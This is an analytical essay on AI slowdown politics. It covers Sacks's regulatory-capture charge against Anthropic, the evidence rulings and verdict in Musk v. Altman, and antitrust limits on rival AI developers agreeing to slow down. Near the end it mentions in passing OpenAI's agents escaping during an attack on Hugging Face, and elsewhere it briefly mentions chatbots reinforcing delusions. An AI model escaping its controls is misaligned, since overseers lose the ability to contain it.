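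A speaker's motive matters when the audience has to rely on evidence only the speaker can see. Sacks concedes that he is in that position when he tells the two companies, "I don't see what you see in the lab." Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that an unreleased model is dangerous. If a developer with nothing to gain would issue a warning 90% of the time about a dangerous model and 10% of the time about a safe one, its warning should raise the outsider's estimate to 50%. If the developer profits from alarm and would issue a warning about a safe model 60% of the time instead of 10%, its warning should raise the estimate to only about 14%.

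If the developer would issue a warning whether or not the risk was real, the estimate of the risk stays at 10%. The developer's bias is a reason to disregard its warning, but it isn't evidence that the risk is lower. The same calculation applies to a developer that says its models are safe.

Independent evaluators would reduce the need to take anyone's word, so METR's alleged ties to Anthropic are a serious question even for people who reject the rest of Sacks's case. Anthropic's June framework would require evaluators to disclose funding and shareholdings, and it suggests assigning evaluators to companies at random in important cases. If the draft bill lets evaluators certify themselves, as Hashim says, it falls well short of Anthropic's framework.

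Motive also matters when someone drafts the details of a law, because an interested party can shape them to its own advantage even if the argument for slowing AI is sound. That argument doesn't establish that 10²⁵ is the right compute threshold or that federal law should override state law.

### Tests of sincerity

Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, but they can check whether it stops before asking others to stop. Anthropic doesn't clearly pass this test. In September, Amodei called on the leading companies to slow down together, and Anthropic didn't begin its own training delay until November, but it didn't make that delay conditional on a new law. Sacks had asked for such a step in September, yet he repeated his accusation of regulatory capture on the day Amodei announced the delay. He could fairly answer that six weeks is too short to prove much, especially while Anthropic keeps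 releasing models.

The answer is mixed, judging by who would bear the burden. Anthropic's proposals would exempt small companies and slow its own research. But they would be harder on a developer just over the size limit than on a larger one, and the measures against China would fall almost entirely on others.

A company that sincerely wants to slow down should also hold that position when its market rank changes. Amodei called for pacing in September, when Sacks was describing Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly, and again in November, when Google was catching up. OhmyNews treats the November timing as a sign that he wanted to stop a rival. His earlier call is evidence against that, but a company has a selfish reason to slow the field both when it leads and when a rival is catching up. Anthropic's support for a rule that kept it behind Google would be stronger evidence of sincerity.

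Zuckerberg's record raises a similar question about motive. He welcomed regulation when his company dominated social media, and in 2026 Meta has spent heavily to oppose AI regulation while trailing the leaders in AI. The two sets of rules differ enough that he could hold both positions honestly.

People with nothing to gain from Anthropic's success support much of what it asks for. The EU set the same 10²⁵ computing threshold, the Carnegie researchers wanted rules based on the size of the developer, and Bengio and Russell would make developers prove that their risks are acceptable. Support is much weaker for the parts of the draft bill that limit the government's power to block a model or override state laws. Those parts are better evidence of self-interest than the threshold is.

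Anthropic could test Sacks's charge by offering to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ while keeping the condition on size. If it refused, it would need to identify the dangerous developers that the higher threshold would miss. If it agreed and Sacks still objected, he would have to say which startups the bill would hurt.

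## How was extinction risk argued in Musk v. Altman?

*Musk v. Altman* went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. OpenAI's lawyers could ask Elon Musk under oath why he had called for a pause in AI development around the time he set up an AI company, whereas Sacks can only infer Anthropic's motives from its conduct. Musk's lawyers wanted the jury to hear that AI might kill everyone. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers admitted much of the evidence about Musk's motives but excluded the expert evidence about extinction. The jury decided the case on a ground that had little to do with Musk's motives or extinction risk.

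### The claims and the counterclaims

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He sued in August 2024, alleging that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had enriched themselves by turning the charity he had funded into a business. His complaint grew to 26 claims, but he dropped the fraud claims just before the trial, and Fortune (2026) reported that only two remained. The first was breach of charitable trust. Musk said OpenAI's leaders had broken their duty to use donations for the charitable purpose they had stated when accepting them. The second was unjust enrichment, a claim to recover gains that a defendant cannot fairly keep. He also accused Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, of assisting the breach.

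Musk wanted Altman off OpenAI's board and an end to the company's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He also sought up to $134 billion, according to Local News Matters. None of these remedies would have required OpenAI to slow its research, although losing its for-profit arm would have made it harder for the company to pay for chips.

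The danger of AI mattered to Musk's case because it explained why OpenAI was founded as a charity. According to TechCrunch's report *Elon Musk's only expert witness at the OpenAI trial*, his lawyers cited old emails in which the founders discussed the need for a public-spirited counterweight to Google DeepMind. In his closing argument, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said OpenAI's leaders had failed to put safety first or share their technology openly, as the founding charter required (Bloomberg Government, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*).

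Musk first tried to stop the conversion before trial, but in March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers denied him a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked it until the court decided the case. Such an order requires a claimant to show that he will probably win, and Musk had not persuaded her of that. She considered it a toss-up whether his donations had created a charitable trust, and she offered an early trial. Later that year OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, but the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026) reported that she said at a January 2026 hearing that a jury must decide whether Altman had promised Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

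OpenAI denied breaking any promise. It accused Musk of suing to harass it and undercut a competitor to xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI (2025) also brought counterclaims against Musk. They allege unfair competition and interference with OpenAI's business prospects, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. OpenAI's main example was the $97.4 billion bid that Musk and other investors made for its assets in February 2025, which it called a sham. Musk denies the allegations, and the jury did not hear the counterclaims in the spring.

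If OpenAI is right, the lawsuit was a way to raise a rival's costs. Musk could still have had a valid claim, because someone who sues out of self-interest may also have suffered a wrong.

### How a judge screens expert evidence

In an American trial, ordinary witnesses mostly describe what they saw and heard, while experts may also give opinions. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge allows an expert's opinion only if the side calling the expert shows that the person is qualified, that the opinion will help the jury decide an issue in the case, and that it rests on enough facts and a reliable method.

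The leading case on the reliability of expert testimony is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court told judges to consider whether anyone can test the expert's method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong and how widely the field accepts it. A p(doom) figure would do badly on most of these criteria, though judges may adapt them and, for some subjects, accept long experience instead.

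Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that one side offers as proof that the statement is true. Courts usually exclude it because the other side cannot question the person who made it. Gonzalez Rogers barred testimony that quoted a *Wall Street Journal* article about Altman's brief removal in 2023, because no witness had written the article. But she allowed testimony about an *Economist* article on AI regulation, because two former OpenAI directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had written it and could be questioned about it.

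Expert witnesses have more freedom to rely on other people's work. A doctor, for example, may rely on a blood test that somebody else carried out, but must use it to reach their own conclusion. An expert who only repeats other people's opinions is giving the jury hearsay backed by an expert's authority.

Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude even relevant and reliable evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial when it tends to make jurors decide for a bad reason, such as fear, not merely when it hurts one side.

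### Russell's four opinions

Gonzalez Rogers applied these rules to Stuart Russell, Musk's AI expert, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* of 25 March 2026. She found him qualified because he had studied AI for nearly fifty years and published extensively on its safety. She then ruled on each opinion in his report.

| Russell's opinion | OpenAI's main objection | Ruling |
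|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Irrelevant to the facts at issue | Allowed |
| Without investment and a better understanding of how to control it, AI presents substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction | Irrelevant to the facts at issue | Allowed |
| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks | Rests on Russell's word and an anonymous news article | Allowed |
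| If nobody adequately addresses the risks, they could become catastrophic | Speculative and unreliable | Excluded |

OpenAI argued that Russell's account of the power and risks of AI did not draw on any examination of OpenAI's own safety practices. The judge thought his general account could still help jurors decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. She also saw no unfair prejudice, because Musk had started a for-profit AI company himself. Presumably she meant that a juror who disliked the idea of building dangerous technology for profit would have reason to dislike both sides.

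The judge also let Russell testify about the AI race. She accepted his experience in AI safety policy as a basis for the opinion and noted that he had cited evidence of massive private investment. Russell could therefore tell a jury that competition pushes companies forward despite the danger, a central claim in the argument for a coordinated slowdown. Her ruling allowed jurors to hear this claim from him but did not endorse it.

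The judge rejected Russell's opinion on catastrophe because of the figures his report cited for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. OpenAI objected that the figures rested "entirely on unsourced hearsay that he hasn't analyzed himself", and Musk's side then confirmed that Russell did not adopt them as his own. Quoting an earlier case, the judge wrote that an expert cannot be "a conduit or transmitter for testimonial hearsay".

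If Russell had told the jury that Dario Amodei puts the risk at 25%, OpenAI's lawyers would have wanted to ask Amodei which outcomes he included, over what period, and how he arrived at the number. Amodei was not there to answer, and Russell could not have answered for him. The hearsay rule would have excluded the figure because Amodei could not be questioned about it, and a careful reader distrusts it for much the same reason.

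The judge added that unfair prejudice substantially outweighed the opinion's value "to the extent it relies on unsupported assertions of such probabilities". That wording left unclear whether Russell could describe a catastrophe without giving odds, and Musk's lawyers raised the question again during the trial.

In the Local News Matters report of the 13 March hearing, however, OpenAI's lawyer attributed the figure of 1 to 3% a year to Russell himself. The judge's order does not mention that figure. The lawyer may have treated a number in Russell's report as Russell's own conclusion, or Musk's side may have dropped the number to save the rest of Russell's testimony. Either way, the lawyer's remark is poor evidence that Russell believes the risk is 1 to 3% a year.

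In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers admitted an imprecise estimate by Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, that 50 to 75% of OpenAI's value came from Musk's contributions. The defendants objected that Wazzan had followed no accepted method and had picked convenient factors. But he had derived the range himself from Musk's share of the early funding, a 2017 plan for dividing up the company, Musk's stake in xAI and Musk's other help. The judge left it to the jury to decide how convincing the estimate was.

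So an expert who gave his own probability of extinction and explained how he reached it might have overcome the hearsay objection. He would still have needed a reliable method for estimating the probability of an event that has never happened, and the judge could have excluded the result under Rule 403. Russell's argument about acceptable risk would not easily have avoided these problems, because it also relies on other people's estimates.

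### OpenAI and the "doomer"

OpenAI had wanted to keep Russell out of the trial altogether. Its motion called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "dystopian" and "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. The Midas Project, a civil society group that monitors OpenAI, accused the company of a double standard. Altman and Russell had both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

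Altman's signature doesn't weaken OpenAI's legal argument about the percentages. The insult is harder to excuse, because OpenAI was mocking Russell for a concern its own chief executive had publicly expressed.

The Midas Project made a better point about the race by citing OpenAI's charter, which warns that the last stages of AGI development could become a race without enough precautions. OpenAI's lawyers argued that a race at the expense of safety had no bearing on the case. But Musk was accusing the company of abandoning its founding commitments, so a danger described in its charter was plainly relevant, and the judge let Russell talk about it.

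The group is itself in a dispute with OpenAI, which subpoenaed it in this lawsuit. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, says the company demanded all the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. He suspected the demand was related to the group's public criticism of OpenAI's conversion.

Musk's lawyers could also have offered Altman's past warnings against him without calling Russell, because the hearsay rule does not exclude a party's own statements when the opposing side offers them. The warnings would have been good evidence of what Altman believed when he raised money for a charity, but they would have added only one more opinion on whether AI will cause extinction.

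### What the jury heard about the danger

On 30 April, before the jury came in, Molo asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to allow more testimony about AI's risks. He said it was "more than a little ironic" to keep scientifically accepted risks from the jurors and, in NTD's account, told her, "We all could die because of AI." She replied that Russell could testify to "the risks I've found credible". In March she had left open whether Russell could discuss extinction or catastrophe without giving figures, and her reply settled that he could not.

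The judge's word "credible" goes further than her written order from March. In that order she objected to second-hand probabilities and their effect on a jury, but she did not find that a catastrophe was impossible or unlikely. She told Molo that "there are risks, sure", and that a federal court might one day hold a trial on whether AI had damaged humanity, but she objected that this trial was about a charitable trust. She also suspected that plenty of people would not want to leave humanity's future "in Mr. Musk's hands", but said this did not matter because the court would not get into those issues.

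Molo had a reasonable argument that extinction risk was relevant. If the founders chose a charity because they feared extinction, the size of the danger helps explain how much the nonprofit form mattered to them. But Musk could prove what the founders had feared without proving that they were right. A jury convinced of the danger might also have punished OpenAI for building advanced AI at all, which Musk had not sued over and was doing himself.

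Musk did tell the jurors that AI "could also kill everyone," recalling his worries when he helped found OpenAI. AP reports that he had "extreme concerns" and expected AI to be smarter than any human as soon as the following year. A witness may describe his own fears to explain why he acted, and jurors can use them as evidence of his purpose. Russell's testimony would have carried more weight as a prediction because he is an expert, so the judge was right to be stricter with it.

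Russell testified on 4 May, at a rate of $5,000 an hour. He began with harm to individuals, including algorithmic discrimination and chatbots that reinforce delusions, such as the belief that Vladimir Putin is an alien. He then discussed harm to society, such as large-scale job losses, and said that computer science students were already struggling to find work. OpenAI's side objected that he was speculating, according to The Verge's *Individual vs. systemic risk*.

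Stuart Russell came closest to the forbidden subject of extinction when he described the race to develop AGI. He told the jury that the first company to develop it would gain a growing lead over everyone else. AP summarized him as saying that this "winner take all" struggle was itself threatening humanity. He also spoke of misalignment and cyberattacks, and concluded that there was a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety", according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026).

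This helped Musk explain why people might want a nonprofit to develop AGI, but it did not show that OpenAI had broken a promise to him. Russell had not reviewed the company's internal safety policies or examined its corporate documents in detail. As eWeek points out, Musk's lawyers still had to connect the general danger to particular decisions at OpenAI. The excluded opinion would not have made that connection, because it also concerned AI in general.

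### Musk's motives as evidence

In her March order, the judge refused most of Musk's request to keep xAI's business out of the trial as irrelevant and prejudicial. She wrote that his involvement in xAI was "highly relevant" and that his credibility and potential financial incentives were "directly at issue". She did not, however, want a trial within the trial about xAI's articles of incorporation. She also allowed evidence of Musk's political activities insofar as he had tried to use political power against competitors, for instance over OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project.

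Musk's motives mattered because much of the case depended on whether jurors believed his account of conversations from years earlier, and a witness who benefits from one version of events has a reason to remember it that way. But his motives alone could not establish whether OpenAI had misused his donations.

Musk was the first witness. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* quotes him as saying that people who build AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns". He testified that he had warned President Obama about AI in 2015, and that he could have founded OpenAI as an ordinary company but chose a nonprofit "for the public good". He said he had accepted investments in OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and 2021 because a cap limited the investors' returns. According to Piedmont Exedra, he thought such investments were compatible with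 a charitable mission unless the cap was so high that it allowed unlimited profits.

OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that Musk's concern for safety grew whenever somebody else was in control, and mostly avoided arguing about whether AI is dangerous. He could point to Musk's proposal in early 2018 to take over OpenAI, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging it into his car company, Tesla. The other founders refused, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. Brockman testified that Musk had said people "needed to know he was in charge".

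Savitt then had Musk confirm that Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and xAI were all for-profit businesses and that xAI had not released its newest models openly. He also raised Musk's 2025 bid for OpenAI's assets, made with several for-profit investors. According to The Mendocino Voice, the implication was that Musk would have run the assets for profit too.

During this cross-examination, Savitt asked why Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter without disclosing that he was setting up xAI. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of others had signed, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. The Verge says he signed shortly before incorporating xAI, but Nevada's company records date the incorporation to 9 March 2023. That is about two weeks before the letter's date, so the company may already have existed when he signed.

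The letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so it didn't forbid anyone to start a company. xAI's first model, which the company presented that November, was weaker than GPT-4, so Musk can say that he kept to the letter's terms. But a halt could also have helped a new company catch up, so readers of the letter would have wanted to know that one of its most famous signatories had such a company. Musk's defense also makes his signature weaker evidence of sincerity, because it suggests that he gave up very little by signing.

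Musk had some answers to the charge that he feared only other people's AI. He testified that xAI was one of several companies pursuing AGI and would probably not get there first (The Verge, *Musk says xAI probably won't be the first to get to AGI*). Savitt showed an old email in which Musk wrote that he had lost confidence in OpenAI as a counterweight to Google DeepMind and had decided to try through Tesla instead. The email supports OpenAI's claim that he wanted control, but it also suggests that his worry about Google was real and led him to turn to Tesla.

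Savitt also showed a post in which Musk promised an "amazing" future with AI and robots. According to The Verge's live updates, Musk replied that some possible futures are good and some are not, and agreed that he promotes xAI with the hopeful version. A person can consistently fear a technology and advertise its benefits, and Altman has also done both.

The cross-examination showed that Musk did not apply to xAI the rule he wanted the court to enforce against OpenAI. This inconsistency did less damage to his legal case than it might seem. He said that OpenAI's founders had accepted his money on the condition that they would run a charity, and nobody had shown that xAI's investors received the same promise. He could still enforce that promise, despite his own conduct at xAI, if the jury believed the founders had made it.

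Some of this evidence reached the jury only because of a fairness rule. A party that raises a subject the judge has excluded "opens the door", and the other side may ask to respond. After Musk compared for-profit and nonprofit motives in his testimony, the judge allowed limited questions on the subject. Lopatto and Robertson reported in The Verge that she did not allow a wider inquiry into xAI's safety record, including an episode in which its chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026), published by the legal news service Law360, reported that on 30 April Musk's lawyers opened the door to potentially damaging evidence about the $97.4 billion bid by failing to object to a document.

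OpenAI lost some of these disputes. In a filing quoted in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, it offered messages from Musk to prove that he was suing "to attack a competitor and its principals". Gonzalez Rogers refused to admit the messages because OpenAI should have introduced them while Musk was testifying.

### The verdict

On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory because his claims sought a fair remedy at the court's discretion. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding at once and said substantial evidence supported it. Fortune (2026) reported that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

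A statute of limitations is a deadline for bringing a claim. According to The American Bazaar, the cut-off dates were 5 August 2021 for the first count, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for the third. The first date is three years before Musk filed his lawsuit, and the second is two years before. The third is three years before the new complaint in which he added Microsoft. OpenAI argued that any harm happened before those dates, so it mattered when Musk had learned what the company was doing.

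Musk maintained that he concluded only in 2023 that OpenAI was becoming a for-profit venture, and that he then hired lawyers to look into it. He also founded xAI that year. OpenAI could argue that he discovered a grievance once he had a competing business to promote, but the timing also fits his own account, that he started both xAI and the lawsuit because he had lost faith in OpenAI.

The jurors found that Musk had brought his claims too late. Under the instructions on the verdict form, they stopped there and never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises to him. None of the questions on the form was about whether AI is dangerous, so the case would not have settled that even if the jurors had answered them all.

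Both sides claimed more than the jury had found. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" in a post quoted by The Decoder (2026), and wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity. He was right that the jury had not reached the merits, but that meant it had not decided whether they had done anything wrong. Savitt described the lawsuit as an attempt to sabotage a competitor, which the jury had not ruled on either. OpenAI had made this accusation throughout the trial and Musk had denied it, as The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* notes.

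### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. A party can normally appeal only when the whole case is over, and several claims remained, so on 19 May he asked Gonzalez Rogers to enter a final judgment on the finished part under Rule 54(b), which lets a judge do so if there is no good reason to wait. By the time of the Mondaq commentary, after 10 August, she had not ruled and he had not filed a notice of appeal. On 26 November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal. The article distinguishes this case from his companies' antitrust suit against OpenAI in Texas, which goes to trial in March 2027. xAI went to the Ninth Circuit in the summer in a separate lawsuit about trade secrets.

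An appeal would be difficult for Musk. Whether he sued in time was largely a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings supported by substantial evidence. He would gain little by challenging the exclusion of Russell's opinion on catastrophe, because it could not have shown when Musk learned of OpenAI's plans.

In the next phase of the case, Musk and xAI claim that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition, for example by discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding its rivals. Gonzalez Rogers expressed doubts about these claims in June, given the "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for fuller arguments. On 1 July she appointed R. David Proctor, a judge from Alabama, to mediate the antitrust claims and any counterclaims, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). If the two sides don't settle,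 OpenAI's counterclaims could still lead to a ruling on whether Musk unlawfully tried to hold the company back.

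## May rival companies agree to slow down under antitrust law?

American antitrust law gives rivals considerable room to work together on safety, but an agreement among the leading AI developers to slow down would probably be illegal unless the government authorised it. In September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions accused OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to compete less.

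### The subscribers' lawsuit

The four subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in federal court in the Northern District of California on 18 September, six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. They want to represent everyone in the United States who has bought an individual subscription to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini since 12 September, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026).

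The plaintiffs describe the alleged agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). They allege that Amodei's essay was the offer and his rivals' replies that day were the acceptance. Musk shared the essay about an hour after it appeared and added "Dario is right", according to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026). Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed agreement. Stan reports that the plaintiffs rely entirely on executives' public statements and press reports.

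The plaintiffs say AI models will improve more slowly than they would have under competition, so a subscription will be worth less. They want a jury trial, triple damages and an injunction that would stop the companies from jointly limiting the pace of development, computing power, training or release dates. Each company could still take its own safety measures.

The plaintiffs don't claim that the fears about AI are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, AP). Someone could accept the whole case for slowing down but think Congress should make the decision, and so want the plaintiffs to win.

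The four companies did not immediately respond when AP asked for comment the day after the filing. On 19 November, Legal 500 still described the issue as a question for a San Francisco judge.

### Did the companies agree?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. Two developers that separately decide to delay their models have not broken it, even if each knows what the other is doing.

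In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet customers accused the regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. They quoted one chief executive as saying that entering a rival's territory might make "a quick dollar" but wouldn't be right. The Supreme Court ended the case because each company could have had its own reasons for staying out. Since then, plaintiffs have had to state facts that plausibly suggest an agreement before they can demand the defendants' internal documents. The *Buist* plaintiffs have only public statements, so meeting this requirement may be the hardest part of their case.

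An older case, *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), helps the plaintiffs. The manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight in each letter, and asked them to make cheaper cinemas charge a minimum price for certain films. The distributors largely did so, though nobody proved that they had discussed it with one another. The Supreme Court held that each had joined a common plan because each knew that the others had received the same invitation. Rivals can therefore make an illegal agreement without signing anything, and the plaintiffs can compare Amodei's essay to the manager's letter.

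The film distributors changed their contracts, but Altman's reply promised much less than a slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reproduces the post, in which Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" but committed OpenAI only to admitting independent evaluators. He named no speed, computing limit or date, and Musk's three words committed him to even less. A judge could find that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to admit evaluators without finding any agreement about speed.

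The plaintiffs' case depends heavily on what the companies said to each other in private. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, Stan reports. Discussions about limits on training would strengthen the case far more than talks about security or evaluators.

The plaintiffs also cite the companies' statements about antitrust law. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew they were coordinating and went ahead anyway.

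That is a possible reading, but people also ask for permission when they are unsure what the law allows. Altman was welcoming federal safety requirements at the time, and he didn't want to put off "the work of providing this confidence", in the words Huamani quotes. He didn't say that OpenAI would slow down.

The companies' own argument for coordination may cause them more trouble. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs cite that phrase, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). Judges looking for a hidden agreement ask whether a company did something that would have made no sense if it were acting alone. If every developer loses by slowing alone, several developers slowing at once is a sign that they agreed to do so.

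So far, rival companies haven't slowed down at the same time. Google kept releasing models through the autumn while Anthropic postponed its training run. An agreement can be illegal even if nobody carries it out, but it is harder to prove when rivals act as though they have none.

### What the subscribers must have lost

Private plaintiffs must also show that the agreement injured them in their business or property, and that the injury came from reduced competition. Customers can meet this requirement if they paid for a product that an illegal agreement made worse.

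Damages could be large even if each subscriber loses little. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and a slowdown makes it worth 5% less. Each subscriber loses $1 a month, which the court would triple to $3. Ten million subscribers could claim $30 million for every month of the slowdown.

The plaintiffs would have to prove something like that 5%, which would mean showing how good the models would have been without the agreement. They also sued six days after the alleged agreement, when it could hardly have affected the models they were using. The injunction is easier to justify this early because it requires only a threatened loss. But the threat has to come from an agreement. Customers have no antitrust claim if Anthropic delays a model by its own choice, even though they may wait longer for a better one.

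### Two ways to judge an agreement

The Sherman Act forbids "every" agreement in restraint of trade, but the Supreme Court has long read it as forbidding only unreasonable ones. Courts treat some kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as unreasonable per se, which means they condemn them without asking whether the particular agreement did any harm.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which the Supreme Court set out in three steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiffs must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market. The defendants may then show that it also helps competition. If the defendants succeed, the plaintiffs can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

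The test a judge applies may decide the case. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court classes as a naked output restriction, meaning a deal between competitors solely to produce less. An agreement to train with less computing power could fit that description, because the companies would offer customers worse models than they could have built.

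The companies could reasonably argue that the per se rule should not apply, because judges reserve it for agreements whose effects they know well and have seldom ruled on an agreement to slow research. They could also say that they still compete on price and features and will sell as many subscriptions as people want.

The closest American precedent is a 1969 case in which the Justice Department accused the major carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls. They settled that year without a ruling. The case shows why prosecutors worry about such agreements, since the carmakers had allegedly delayed a technology that would have protected the public. In the AI dispute, by contrast, Amodei wants to slow down a technology he considers dangerous.

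### Why safety is a weak defence

Even under the rule of reason, the defendants have to show a benefit to competition, not just to the public. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which the society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and put lives at risk.

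The Supreme Court refused to consider whether that was true. It reasoned that Congress had decided in favour of competition when it passed the Sherman Act, so judges could not decide that competition was bad for a particular trade. Cars, drugs and aircraft parts can all kill people if badly made, so an exception for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

The Court has not relaxed its position since. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the organisation that runs American college sport asked for special treatment because of its social aims, and all nine justices refused. The *Buist* plaintiffs make almost the same argument as the 1978 decision. They write that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

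A client can get a safe building by paying for a careful engineer, but a customer who pays for a careful AI company gets no protection if a rival loses control of its system. Competition therefore gives AI developers little reason to prevent that kind of disaster. This difference from engineering is partly one of degree, because a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer.

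Regulation is the usual remedy for harm to third parties. It binds every company, and voters can change it. A private agreement binds only the companies that join it, and those companies decide how much safety is enough. The market's failure to prevent this harm is therefore a good argument for legislation but a poor one for letting competitors regulate themselves.

Developers could argue that safety benefits competition. Common tests, for example, might let customers compare models and make them more willing to buy. This argument is much harder to make for a halt to training, because a developer can sell a safe model without its rivals stopping. Plaintiffs could also point to alternatives that would harm competition less, such as each company pausing on its own.

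Safety and antitrust law also conflict over how many developers should take part. A joint slowdown prevents a dangerous race only if nearly all the leading developers join, but that leaves customers with no alternative supplier. A slowdown by just two developers would harm competition less, but it would also do less to prevent a catastrophe.

### Asking the government together

Competitors have much more freedom when they lobby. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railway companies had run a joint publicity campaign to turn lawmakers and the public against rival truckers. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not cover joint attempts to persuade the government to act, even if the companies want to destroy a competitor. It confirmed this in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), and lawyers now call the rule the Noerr-Pennington doctrine.

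Antitrust law therefore allows Anthropic and OpenAI to campaign together for a law that slows everyone down, even if Sacks were right that Anthropic wants rules to hold back its rivals. *Pacing the Frontier* is a request to the US government, so the doctrine protects it too, and the *Buist* plaintiffs say they don't object to such requests. The plaintiffs may still be able to use the letter as evidence of what the companies were thinking, since the Court said in *Pennington* that a judge may admit evidence of lobbying to show the purpose of other conduct.

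Companies lose this protection if they use a private agreement to put pressure on the government. In 1983, lawyers paid by the city of Washington to defend poor people agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that better pay would give their clients a better defence. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal per se, however good its motives. Developers who jointly stopped training until Congress passed a safety law would be in a similar position. The developers could reply that the lawyers wanted more money for themselves, whereas a halt would cost developers money, but they would be taking a serious risk.

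### Four agreements, from safest to riskiest

Developers could cooperate on safety without agreeing to slow down. The legal risk depends mostly on how much each company can still decide for itself.

| What the companies agree to do | What each can still decide | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Warn one another about attacks and security flaws | Everything about its own models | Lawful if they share only safety information |
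| Use the same safety tests | What to do about the results | Usually lawful under the rule of reason |
| Release no model that fails an agreed test | How fast to develop, but not when to release | Uncertain |
| Stop training for a set time | How to sell its existing models | Probably illegal, perhaps per se |

Warnings about threats are the easiest kind of sharing to justify under antitrust law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, said in 2014 that the law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. The next year Congress passed a temporary exemption for sharing cyber threat data, which it has since extended. After the attack on Hugging Face, for instance, OpenAI could tell its rivals how its agents had escaped. OpenAI would be wise to leave out release plans and computing budgets, which rivals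 could use to match one another's speed.

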